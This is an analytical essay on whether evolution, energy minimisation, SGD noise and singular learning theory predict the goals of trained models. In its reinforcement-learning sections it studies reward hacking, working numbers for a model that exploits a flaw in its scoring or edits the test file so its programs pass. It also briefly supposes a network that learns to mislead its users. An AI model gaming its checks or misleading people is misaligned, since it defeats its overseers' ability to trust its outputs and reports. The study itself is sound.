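Even biologists who agree that organisms maximise something disagree about what it is. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed a measure called folk inclusive fitness, which includes the offspring an organism gains through others' help. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, object that this counts some offspring twice. Suppose a gene makes animals give up one offspring each so that their full siblings have 1.5 more in total. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit is worth 0.75, which is less than the one offspring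 given up, and selection opposes the gene. The folk measure also counts the 0.75 offspring that the animal gains from its siblings' help, which wrongly implies that selection favours the gene. Fromhage and Jennions propose correcting this by counting only what would change if this one animal stopped helping. Wild and West reply that the corrected measure gets the right answer only because two errors cancel.

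### Conflict within an organism

Okasha (2022), a philosopher of biology, asks in *Goal Attributions in Biology* whether statements about the goals of organisms express facts, a human bias or a useful heuristic. He thinks organisms are the best candidates for such statements because their parts usually serve a common purpose. He also stresses that the models in which selection produces fitness-maximising organisms rest on restrictive assumptions. Grafen's proofs, for example, assume that each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of reaching any given offspring.

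The t haplotype, a stretch of DNA in house mice, is an exception to this rule. A male with one copy often passes it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring instead of half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies. Suppose that carrying one copy also cut a male's offspring from ten to six. An ordinary gene would reach five of the ten, while the t haplotype would reach 5.4 of the six on average, so transmission through males would still make it more common even though those males had fewer offspring.

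Such conflicts don't usually stop organisms from working as a unit. Levin and Grafen explain that most genes in a genome gain from the same outcomes, so selection tends to favour genes that suppress those that gain at the others' expense. But while a conflict lasts, selection favours different outcomes for the gene and the mouse. Ordinary gradient descent has no direct counterpart to this conflict, since it adjusts every parameter to reduce one shared loss and no parameter can spread by copying itself.

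### Is fitness only a measure?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, argues that evolution does not select for fitness at all. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for light colour. The colour gene has a light variant, which makes up 60 per cent of the copies, and a dark one. The breeder breeds all the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which raises the light variant's share to 67.5 per cent. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light variant leaves 45 copies for every one at the start and the dark variant leaves 32.5. The light variant is fitter, but the breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was.

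The arithmetic is the same if birds choose, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also acts on particular traits and that fitness measures its strength. An earlier philosophy paper, *Concepts of fitness and selection*, takes a similar view. It argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four common definitions, and that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

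Sotala adds that the favoured traits keep changing. Some bacteria produce a toxin along with its antidote, which helps them while their rivals are vulnerable. Once only immune bacteria are left, the toxin is a waste of energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, so bacteria with both can invade again. Since no single trait was the target throughout, Sotala sees no reason to expect evolved minds to pursue fitness. He expects them to pursue what selection favoured, such as the survival of their children. An AI system trained on one unchanging criterion should then be more likely to pursue that criterion than the evolution argument suggests.

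Critics replied that fitness plays a different causal role when a breeder selects moths than when birds do. A breeder could choose a colour at random, and moths of that colour would be fitter because of the choice. In nature, a colour spreads because moths of that colour survive and reproduce better, and when the surroundings change, the favoured colour changes for the same reason. Reproductive success explains the whole sequence of favoured traits, which no particular colour does. This reply seems right and is compatible with Sotala's arithmetic.

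They also pointed out that objectives change in reinforcement learning, especially when several agents learn together. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, trained partly against earlier versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak opponents earns reward early in training but may stop doing so once opponents learn to counter it. Sotala responds that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas selection first favoured the bacteria's toxin and then acted against it. But this compares AlphaGo's goal with the bacteria's tactic. Making the toxin corresponds to using a particular tactic in Go, and leaving more descendants than rivals corresponds to winning.

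The prisoner's dilemma makes the parallel exact. Suppose two learning agents play it repeatedly, with the payoffs as rewards, and neither reacts to earlier rounds. One cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The slope of the first agent's expected reward with respect to p is −(1 + q), which is negative for any q, so gradient steps always lower p. The same holds for q. If both probabilities start at 0.9, each agent's expected reward is 2.89, and training lowers it to 1. The payoff table stays the same, but the expected reward from a given behaviour changes as the other agent learns, just as it did for the evolving population. The contrast between a fixed loss and a changing fitness is therefore strong for pretraining on a fixed body of text but much weaker for agents that train against one another.

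There is another objection to Sotala's hopeful conclusion about AI. Selection favours any trait that has the right effects in the conditions where selection operates, however it produces them. Evolution therefore had no way to select for "fitness itself" instead of hunger, fear and parental love. Training on a fixed objective has the same limitation. In the two-parameter network, the loss function never changed, but it still could not separate (3, 0) from (0, 6). Keeping the objective fixed removes one source of uncertainty about what a model learns, but it doesn't settle which of several solutions with the same effects in training the model will learn.

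Sotala accepts a weaker form of the argument from evolution, that a drive can persist after its consequences have changed, so a goal learned in training may have unintended effects in a new setting. He rejects the claim that evolution shows that drastic departures are the default. That disagreement is mostly about how to interpret human behaviour, including contraception and falling birth rates.

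### Does it matter that evolution has no goals?

A simpler objection is that evolution doesn't want anything, so humans can't have failed to do what it wanted. The usual reply is that gradient descent doesn't want anything either. It changes parameters according to a formula, and any intention belongs to the engineer who chose the loss.

The reply works because we can restate the claim about evolution without a goal. Gene variants tended to spread when they raised their carriers' inclusive fitness in the conditions of the time. This can be true even if average fitness fell and no organism reached an optimum. Biologists who describe organisms as if they had goals limit their claims in a similar way. According to a summary of Okasha's 2023 work on agency in biology, they use this language to understand how evolution shaped a trait, without deciding whether the organism really is an agent, and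 they don't usually apply it to the evolutionary process itself.

The objection still counts against describing humans as "misaligned with evolution". A trained model can fall short of what its developers wanted before training began, and they can notice this and change the loss. Calling an evolved animal misaligned can only mean that it pursues something other than the effect that made its genes spread.

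## Where does a neural network literally minimise energy?

Some neural networks are designed to lower an energy every time someone uses them. The physicist John Hopfield described the best-known kind in 1982, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop a noisy version. A standard language model does not lower an energy when someone uses it, although its training, its outputs and parts of its design can all be written in the same mathematical terms.

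### Hopfield networks

A Hopfield network stores patterns and repairs damaged copies of them. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and each pair of units i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ that is the same in both directions. If sᵢ is the value of unit i, the energy of a state is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

with each pair counted once. A positive weight lowers the energy when its two units agree, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. To store a pattern, an engineer sets each weight to the product of the two units' values in that pattern.

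Storing (1, −1, 1) gives a weight of +1 between the outer units and −1 between the middle unit and each outer unit. Suppose the network starts at (1, 1, 1), where the middle unit is wrong. The energy is −(−1 + 1 − 1) = +1. The network updates one unit at a time. Each unit multiplies every other unit's value by the weight between them, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total, or keeps its value if the total is zero. For the middle unit the total is −2, so it flips to −1. The network has now reached the stored pattern, where the energy is −3 and further updates change nothing.

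No update can raise the energy. An update changes only the terms containing the updated unit, which add up to −sᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the unit's total input. After the update, sᵢ has the same sign as hᵢ, so these terms equal −|hᵢ|, their lowest possible value. If the unit flipped, they equalled +|hᵢ| before, so the energy fell by 2|hᵢ|, which is 4 in the example. Since every flip lowers the energy and the network has a finite number of states, the flips must eventually stop.

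Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses that this proof depends heavily on its conditions. The units must update one at a time. If two units joined by a weight of −1 both start at +1 and update together, they flip to −1, then back to +1, and so on forever. The weights must also be the same in both directions. If unit A copies unit B while B takes the opposite value to A, the pair keeps cycling through the same four states, and no quantity can fall at every step of a cycle.

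Even when the conditions hold, the network may stop at the wrong minimum. If the example network starts from (1, 1, −1), which has two wrong units, it ends at (−1, 1, −1). This is the mirror image of the stored pattern and has the same energy, −3. Storing several patterns creates other unintended minima, such as the pattern formed by taking the majority value of three stored patterns at each unit. In large networks of this type, recall of random patterns breaks down once there are more than about 0.138 patterns per unit.

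*Learning About Learning* (2026) describes this energy as a mathematical construct for understanding the network, unlike the energy of a magnet. It also groups the energy with the cost function in optimisation and the fitness function in evolutionary biology, because all three fall over time or reach an extreme value at a stable state. Fitness belongs in that group only in special cases, since selection drove average fitness to its minimum in the prisoner's dilemma.

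### Energy and loss in the same device

Some devices minimise physical energy as they learn. *The Physical Effects of Learning* (Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, 2024) studies networks of springs. When someone pulls on part of the network, its joints move until the energy is as low as possible. A much slower learning process adjusts the stiffness of the springs so that the joints end up closer to where the designer wants them. The network therefore has two landscapes, one of energy over the positions of the joints and one of learning error over the stiffnesses of the springs.

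A single spring shows why the energy landscape and the loss landscape must be kept separate. If the spring has stiffness k and someone pulls it with a force of 6, its energy at stretch x is ½kx² − 6x, which is lowest at x = 6/k. Suppose the designer wants a stretch of 3. With k = 3, the spring stretches by 2, so the squared error is 1. Training that lowers k to 2 brings the stretch to 3 and the error to 0. The spring settles at its energy minimum both before and after training, but training moves that minimum to the stretch the designer wants.

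When a Hopfield network runs, the states of its units likewise change while its weights stay fixed. Someone who claims that a network "minimises" something therefore has to specify both the quantity and what is changing to reduce it.

### Boltzmann machines and energy-based models

A Boltzmann machine is a Hopfield network with random noise. Each unit becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2h/T)), where h is its total input and T is the temperature. In the example, the middle unit has h = −2, so at temperature 1 it becomes −1 about 98 per cent of the time. The machine never settles permanently, but after a long run its states follow the Boltzmann distribution. At temperature 1 the three-unit network spends about 95 per cent of its time at the stored pattern or its mirror image. At temperature 4 it spends less than half its time there, because the six other states are together more likely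 than those two. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (Rooke, Krotov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with noise minimises free energy instead of energy.

Training a Boltzmann machine means finding weights that make its distribution match that of some data. Hohm derives the rule for adjusting the weights by gradient descent on a measure of the mismatch. The weight between two units rises if they agree more often in the data than when the machine runs freely, and falls if they agree less often. Here, too, training reduces a different quantity, the mismatch, from the one the machine reduces in use.

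Energy-based models extend the idea to anything that can be scored. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) defines them as models that give each possible output x an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)). The output might be an image or a robot's path, and low energy means it is plausible. Energies can be added, so combining an energy for natural movement with one for avoiding obstacles favours paths that satisfy both. The main difficulty is that turning energies into probabilities requires a sum over every possible output, which usually takes far too long to compute.

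### What happens when a language model answers

A standard language model's weights are fixed during use. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Rooke and colleagues observe that engineers design most modern networks without considering any energy landscape.

In pretraining, the loss on each token of the training text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. When a user types the same words, there is no actual next token to compare with, so the model computes no loss. It draws "Paris" nine times in ten, and its weights stay the same whichever token it draws. The training loss is a function of the weights, so generating a reply with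 fixed weights cannot lower it.

Training reduces a model's loss, but that doesn't mean the finished model wants low loss. A model that wanted low loss would have it as a learned goal, and might push conversations towards repetitive text because it is easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't directly favour this behaviour, because the training text is already written and the model's predictions can't change what comes next.

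This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the model's output does affect its score. A model could learn to pursue high reward. Experiments on reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in the scoring, are relevant to whether any models do this.

There are two serious arguments that language models do minimise energy. The first concerns attention, the operation that lets a model use information from earlier tokens. Dai and Du show that an attention update has the same formula as one energy-minimising step in a modern version of the Hopfield network. Dehghani accepts this, but only for the case where the network returns the same patterns it matches against. Language models usually learn separate patterns for matching and returning. They also pass the text once through a stack of different layers, whereas a Hopfield network repeats one rule until it settles.

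The other argument comes from Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, who prove that every next-token model has an exact equivalent that assigns an energy to each whole reply. In the equivalent, the score of a next token includes a term that summarises everything that could follow it. A model that produces one token at a time can therefore take later tokens into account, which is a real result about planning. (The exact match holds for unrestricted functions, which a trained network can only approximate.)

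But the equivalence doesn't mean that sampling tokens is a descent in energy. Any distribution without zero probabilities can be written in Boltzmann form by defining the energy as minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Every face of a fair die then has the same energy, about 1.79, so rolling the die doesn't lower it.

Always choosing the most probable next token can miss the lowest-energy reply, which is the most probable reply as a whole. Suppose a reply starts with A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If A has ten equally likely continuations and one continuation of B has probability 0.9, choosing A leads to a reply with probability 0.06, while the best reply starting with B has probability 0.36.

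Some systems search for low energy when they run. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) describes models that refine a prediction over as many steps as needed and use its energy to judge how good it is. Dai and Du also count generating several answers and keeping the one that a checking program scores highest as a search for low energy. The energy in these systems comes from a learned function or the checker, so low energy means that the answer scores well, not that the training loss has fallen.

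### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that brains, and living things generally, maintain themselves by minimising a free energy. If every agent did this, it might reveal something about the goals of any system that learns. Domenikos and Leong (2025), in *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems*, explain that Friston's quantity, variational free energy, differs from thermodynamic free energy, although both consist of an energy term minus an entropy term. A physical system that minimises thermodynamic free energy moves towards equilibrium, as when salt dissolves in water. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that an organism's internal model gives to what the organism senses.

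An organism can reduce surprise by improving its model or by acting. For example, if a person's model gives high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, putting on a coat in the cold keeps surprise low. The pretraining loss of a language model is also an average surprise, but during pretraining the model can reduce it only by improving its predictions, because its outputs don't change the text.

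The main objection is that the principle fits almost any system that persists, and so predicts little about goals. A stone stays within a narrow range of states, and one can always write a model that makes those states probable. For an organism, the model must already contain the goal. Critics have asked why an animal that minimises surprise doesn't stay in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that its model gives a low probability to being hungry in a dark room, so staying there would be surprising. This is consistent, but a similar answer would work for an animal that preferred dark rooms.

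Defenders often accept that the principle itself is a framework, and look for testable predictions in specific brain models built from it. Those models may turn out to be good, but predicting what a trained system will pursue would still require finding out what its internal model treats as probable, which is about as hard as finding out its goals directly.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

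Free energy has a more exact use in post-training. Engineers often reward a language model for good replies while penalising it for moving away from the starting model. Let p be a reply's probability under the starting model, q its new probability and R its reward. The quantity to maximise is

Σ qR − β Σ q ln(q/p)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

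To find the best q, consider moving a little probability from one reply to another. Adding probability to a reply changes the total at a rate of R − β ln(q/p) − β, and removing it has the opposite effect. At the optimum no such move can help, so R − β ln(q/p) must equal the same number, c, for every reply. Solving for q gives q = p × exp((R − c)/β). Since c is the same for every reply, it only scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

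new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

This is a Boltzmann distribution in which β is the temperature and the energy of a reply is −R − β ln p, so replies with high reward or high starting probability have low energy. An engineer chooses this temperature, which is separate from the temperature that some researchers ascribe to the noise in SGD.

Suppose a model can give an honest reply that earns a reward of 1, a careless one that earns 0, or one that exploits a flaw in the scoring and earns 3.

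| Reply | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 95.4% | 93.0% | 23.2% |
| Careless | 9.9% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Cheating | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 76.8% |

The reward favours cheating in every column, but when the penalty is strong it mainly replaces careless replies with honest ones. An engineer who watched only the honest share would see it rise at β = 1 and might not notice that cheating had become eight times as common. The honest reply starts 900 times as likely as the cheating one. Cheating overtakes it once exp(2/β) exceeds 900, which happens when β falls below about 0.29, so a modest change in β can make cheating the most common reply.

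None of this requires the model to want reward, since a table with three entries could satisfy the formula exactly.

### What the optimum leaves out

A real training run may also end far from this optimum, because it stops after a finite number of updates and every update changes weights that affect many replies at once. Computing the optimum exactly would require a sum over every possible reply, and with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ replies that are 100 tokens long. Blondel and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way of approximating the optimal distribution with a next-token model.

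The training algorithm also can't reward a reply that is never sampled. If cheating has a probability of 0.001, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 10 per cent in a hundred samples and 63 per cent in a thousand. Suppose cheating started at one in a billion instead, with honest replies still at about 90 per cent. At β = 0.1 the formula would raise cheating to 35 per cent of replies, but a run that sampled a million replies would almost certainly never produce a case of it.

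*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) builds on this gap, using the free-energy form to distinguish post-training that makes existing behaviour more common from post-training that brings new behaviour within reach. The test is whether the starting model already produces the behaviour if enough replies are sampled. The cheating reply in the table passes, since ten thousand samples would contain about ten cases, so an engineer could find the problem before training made it common. But a solution that needs five steps, each with a 1 per cent chance, appears on average once in ten billion attempts. To reach it, reinforcement learning would usually need an addition such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions or a reward for each step.

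Li and Liu describe common behaviours as basins, rare ones as tails and hard-to-reach ones as lying behind barriers. They call these words shorthand and do not assume that training reaches thermodynamic equilibrium. Their treatment of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, shows why this caution is right. They define the energy of a reply as −β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the examples to its probability under the starting model. Matching the examples is then optimal whatever they are, so the energy adds no prediction. An energy defined from a reward has more content because the engineer fixes the reward before training.

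The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't determine what happens on prompts absent from training. Suppose every training prompt is a programming task and cheating means editing the file that tests the program. One model might learn to edit test files, and another might learn to do whatever raises its score. Both could cheat on 77 per cent of the training prompts, but they might behave quite differently when asked for medical advice, where there is no test file to edit.

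## Does training settle as a physical system does?

If a network mutates under the simulated-annealing rule for long enough, its weights end up following a Boltzmann distribution, with the loss in place of the energy. Engineers hardly ever train networks that way. They use SGD or one of its variants, whose randomness comes from the choice of training examples. This noise differs from thermal noise in ways that affect where training ends.

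### A particle under random kicks

Suppose a network with one parameter outputs w times its input, and has two training examples. Both have input 1, but the correct outputs are 2 and 4. No value of w fits both, and the average squared error is lowest at w = 3, where it is 1. If each step uses one example picked at random, and the learning rate (the number that multiplies the slope) is 0.05, then each step moves w a tenth of the way towards either 2 or 4. Even from w = 3, where the slope of the average squared error is zero, the next step goes to 2.9 or 3.1. So w never settles. It keeps moving around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, which adds 0.053 to the average squared error. A learning rate of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.10 and the added error to 0.010.

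This is how a particle behaves if it rolls towards the bottom of a valley while heat kicks it about. Averaging the slope over a batch of B examples divides the variance of the kicks by B, so for small learning rates the effective temperature is

T = (learning rate / 2B) × variance of the slope between examples

In the example, the two slopes at w = 3 are +2 and −2, so their variance is 4 and the temperature T is 0.1. At that temperature, a Boltzmann distribution, with probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), is a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.22, close to the actual 0.23.

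The formula is only a rough guide for real networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that it leaves out momentum, which at a common setting multiplies the temperature by ten, and that it fails for large batches. Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the temperature of a single-layer classifier by comparing how much its weights fluctuate with how far they move in response to a small push. The temperature rose with the learning rate, as expected, but was highest at intermediate batch sizes. Their version of SGD sums the slopes in a batch instead of averaging them, so a small batch also means a small step, which probably explains part of this pattern.

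Even a rough temperature can help an engineer choose settings. In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) varied the ratio of learning rate to batch size and the size of the initial weights in a network with two hidden layers. The network learned well in one region of the resulting map. Fluctuations prevented learning when the ratio was too high, and the network jammed when the initial weights were too large.

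### When is the energy the loss?

The Boltzmann formula with the loss as energy applies only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and at every setting of the parameters. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) studied SGD without this restriction in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*. Assuming that SGD reaches a steady state and that the forces meet one further condition, they proved that it minimises a free energy, defined as the average of some potential, minus temperature times entropy. That potential equals the training loss only if the noise is the same in all directions.

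Suppose, for example, that the loss is ½(x² + y²) and the temperature is 0.1 along x but 0.01 along y. The points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both have a loss of 0.125, but SGD is about 77,000 times as likely to be near the first. If the probability depended only on the loss, the two would be equally likely. The noise in real networks is much more uneven than this. In the small image classifiers that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, nearly all the noise lay in 0.3 to 2 per cent of the available directions.

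Uneven noise can also keep the parameters circulating. Suppose a valley is steep along x and shallow along y, and the noise always pushes x and y up together or down together. After a push along this diagonal, the steep slope brings x back quickly while y takes much longer, so the parameters return by a different path. A push in the opposite direction produces a loop that turns the same way, so the parameters circulate on average. A physical system at equilibrium has no such average circulation, so a film of it looks equally plausible run forwards or backwards.

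Chaudhari and Soatto looked for such loops by training a very small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. Its weights had slow periodic components and stayed correlated with their own past for far longer than they would if they were only jittering around a minimum. This suggests loops but doesn't establish them, because slow drift along a flat direction would also produce long correlations. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, used a more direct test, measuring a quantity that changes sign when two successive parameter settings are swapped. Its average would be zero if training looked the same forwards and backwards. In convolutional networks (a standard design for classifying images) the average was not zero, although some of the runs may not have settled completely.

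### Testing the free-energy analogy

SGD could still behave, in a looser sense, like a system with a temperature. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. Each run lasted 1.6 million steps at a fixed learning rate. They recorded the loss at which each run levelled off, and estimated the entropy from how widely 1,000 successive snapshots of the weights were spread. For each run, they looked for a temperature at which that run had a lower value of loss minus temperature times entropy than any other run.

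There may be no such temperature. If three runs have losses of 1, 2 and 3 and entropies of 0, 2 and 3, the middle run has the lowest free energy at any temperature between 0.5 and 1. If the losses are the same but the entropies are 0, 1 and 4, the middle run doesn't have the lowest free energy at any temperature.

For a small network that could not fit all its training data, a suitable temperature existed over a broad range of learning rates and rose steadily as the learning rate increased. A network with eight times as many channels gave the same result at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its loss and entropy kept falling and its temperature dropped towards zero. Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute this to the way the noise behaves. If both examples in the one-parameter network had the correct output 3, both slopes would be zero at w = 3 and the kicks would stop. Similarly, when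 a network can fit every example, its noise disappears as it approaches a perfect fit, unlike the heat from a surrounding bath.

The test compares each run only with runs at other learning rates, so it does not show that SGD minimises loss minus temperature times entropy over all possible distributions. If it did so, SGD would end in the Boltzmann distribution for the loss, which uneven noise rules out. The study covers only plain SGD, without momentum or Adam, at one batch size, and its entropy estimates may be biased.

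In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), largely the same group, extended the analogy to pressure and volume. They studied networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. Layers that normalise their inputs, common in modern networks, give the weights before them this property. The slope then has no component along the weight vector, so each step down the slope is at right angles to the vector and makes it slightly longer. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, counteracts this lengthening until the two balance. If the noise is the same in all directions, the balance has the form of the ideal gas law, pressure × volume = R × temperature. Weight decay corresponds to pressure, half the squared length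 of the weight vector corresponds to volume, and R is (d − 1)/2, where d is the number of parameters.

The law held in simulations with three parameters. The main test on a real network used a ResNet-18 image classifier slimmed down to 43,692 parameters. Its noise strength varied with the settings, which the simple theory doesn't allow. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues used the measured noise, the theory accurately predicted the length of the weight vector except where learning rate and weight decay were both large. A predicted relation between the entropy and these two settings, the counterpart of a Maxwell relation in thermodynamics, held to within about 3 per cent. The researchers could not check whether the network minimised its free energy, because nobody knows the potential when the noise is uneven.

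Itin shows that a scaling symmetry explains the agreement of 3 per cent, so the agreement isn't good evidence for thermal equilibrium. If an engineer multiplies the learning rate by four and divides the weight decay by four, the network can follow exactly the same path with every weight twice as large. Doubling the weights changes the entropy by a fixed amount, whatever distribution they follow. The relation would therefore hold equally well for a network that circulated forever. Testing a physical analogy requires checking whether its successful predictions would also hold if the analogy were false.

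### Entropic forces

Noise can push a network in a particular direction even where the loss is flat. An example is a particle in a long valley that has a level floor but is narrower in some places than in others. Noise keeps kicking the particle a little way up the walls, and where the valley narrows, the slope of the walls pushes it back partly along the valley, towards the wider end. Physicists call this an entropic force, because it grows with temperature and vanishes without noise. If the curvature across the valley is four times as great in one place as in another, the valley is half as wide there and the particle is half as likely to be there. The effect multiplies over dimensions, so if 1,000 directions each have 1 per cent more curvature in one place than in another, the particle is less than 1 per cent as likely to be there.

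Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab looked for this force in image classifiers in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025). Earlier researchers had found that separately trained networks are often joined by a low-loss path through parameter space, so it was puzzling that SGD rarely moves along these paths. Di Carlo and colleagues traced several and found that the curvature rises steeply away from the ends, although the loss does not. They then placed networks part of the way along a path, ran SGD in bursts of 15 steps, and moved the network back to the nearest point on the path after each burst. The networks drifted to the nearer end. Close to the end they kept going even though the loss was rising slightly, so the entropic force was stronger than the slope of the loss. The drift was faster with small batches and high learning rates, as the temperature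 formula predicts, and stronger with momentum and with Adam.

Without intervention, SGD leaves the path. The experiment therefore shows that a force acts along the path, but not that ordinary training would return to the same end. Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that curvature might keep networks away from solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly.

Their networks classify images, and the effect may be smaller in language models. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training (2025)* trained language models at three different learning rates and compared them at points where the learning rate summed over training steps was equal. Strong entropic forces should have separated the curves of validation loss (the loss on text held back from training), but the curves nearly coincided, which suggests the effect is slight.

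Researchers often say that SGD tends to find flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and that such solutions generalise better. Heat only partly explains this tendency. Even without noise, gradient descent cannot stay in a valley whose curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. In the one-parameter network, the slope changes by 2 for each unit of w, so with any learning rate above 1, each step would overshoot the minimum by more than the last. As Huang and Deng describe, gradient descent on the full data set tends to move towards sharper regions until it reaches the curvature limit, whereas SGD usually settles somewhere flatter. They also caution that in many networks one can rescale the weights so that the curvature changes and the outputs don't, and that some kinds of label noise reverse the tendency towards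 flatness.

The physics of escaping from a valley doesn't carry over exactly to SGD. For a particle in ordinary heat, the time to escape grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. The noise in SGD changes with the loss itself, and for squared error, theoretical work that Huang and Deng review finds that the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier. Someone who used the physics formula could badly misjudge how long a network will stay in a valley.

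### How much room does a solution have?

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a more exact account of why the amount of room around a solution matters. It describes Bayesian learning, which uses Bayes' rule to give every setting of the parameters a weight. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For a large number of training examples, n, it is approximately

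F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest average loss in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the loss limit falls towards L. With n examples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L have much weight. Their volume shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

If the loss is w², it stays below 0.0001 over a range of w that is 0.02 wide, and λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the range is 0.2 wide and λ is ¼. The earlier network, whose loss is zero along the line 2w + b = 6, has two parameters, but its λ is also ½ because the data constrain only one combination of them. If two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the smaller λ, which *Patterning (2026)* describes as a preference for simpler solutions.

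When the losses differ, the winner depends on the amount of data. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.010 and a λ of 50, while solution B has a slightly worse loss of 0.012 but a λ of only 20:

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 561 | 304 | B |
| 182,000 | 2,426 | 2,426 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 10,691 | 12,276 | A |

Adding data works like cooling. Dividing the formula by n gives L + λ(log n)/n. The second term shrinks as n grows, just as the number of available states matters less at low temperature. The preferred solution also switches suddenly. Around 182,000 examples, adding about 2,400 more shifts the odds from nine to one for B to nine to one for A, although neither solution has changed.

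Researchers dispute how much of this applies to networks trained by SGD. *Math for AI safety (2026)* says that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, but argues that SGD is closer to Bayesian learning than it appears, because it can be derived as an approximation of a Bayesian update rule. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks (2026)*, SGD approximates Bayesian inference only if the noise is the same in all directions and the loss is non-degenerate, meaning that it has no flat directions at its minima. Real networks violate both conditions. The second condition is a particular problem because singular learning theory is designed to handle losses that do have flat directions.

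The formula also compares data sets of different sizes, whereas the sudden changes people observe during training happen as the number of steps grows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape (2026)* reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls its relation to the stages of SGD training conjectural.

Supporters can avoid part of the problem by estimating λ only near the parameters that SGD has reached. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data (2026)* describes the method, which treats that neighbourhood as a small Bayesian model and estimates λ by sampling. *From Global to Local (2025)* reports that changes in this local λ during training correspond to qualitative changes in what the model does, so the measurement is useful whether or not SGD is Bayesian. But it describes only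 the place that training has reached, and is not enough by itself to predict where training will go next.

### From volume to goals

These theories make predictions that engineers can use. Lowering the learning rate late in training should reduce the jitter and therefore the loss, and smaller batches should usually lead to flatter solutions. A jump in the local λ suggests that a new piece of internal structure has formed, but engineers can't tell from the jump what the structure is for, because a network could show the same jump after learning to recognise rhymes or after learning to mislead its users.

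The gap is wider for learned goals. Suppose an engineer trains a network to walk through mazes in which a gold coin and a silver coin always lie on the same square. One possible solution heads for gold and another for silver, so the two would go to different places if the coins were on different squares. If the two colours reach the network through separate but interchangeable inputs, swapping the weights attached to those inputs turns one solution into the other. Both solutions then have the same loss, curvature, noise and λ, so we can't use these quantities to predict which goal the network will learn.

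If the inputs are not interchangeable, λ may favour one coin. To test this, for each coin someone would have to identify a network that pursues it and then estimate λ around that network. Arguments that predict goals by counting the parameter settings that lead to them also require identifying which networks pursue which goals, because the theory weights solutions by their volume but does not specify their goals.

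## What does human evolution suggest about the goals of trained systems?

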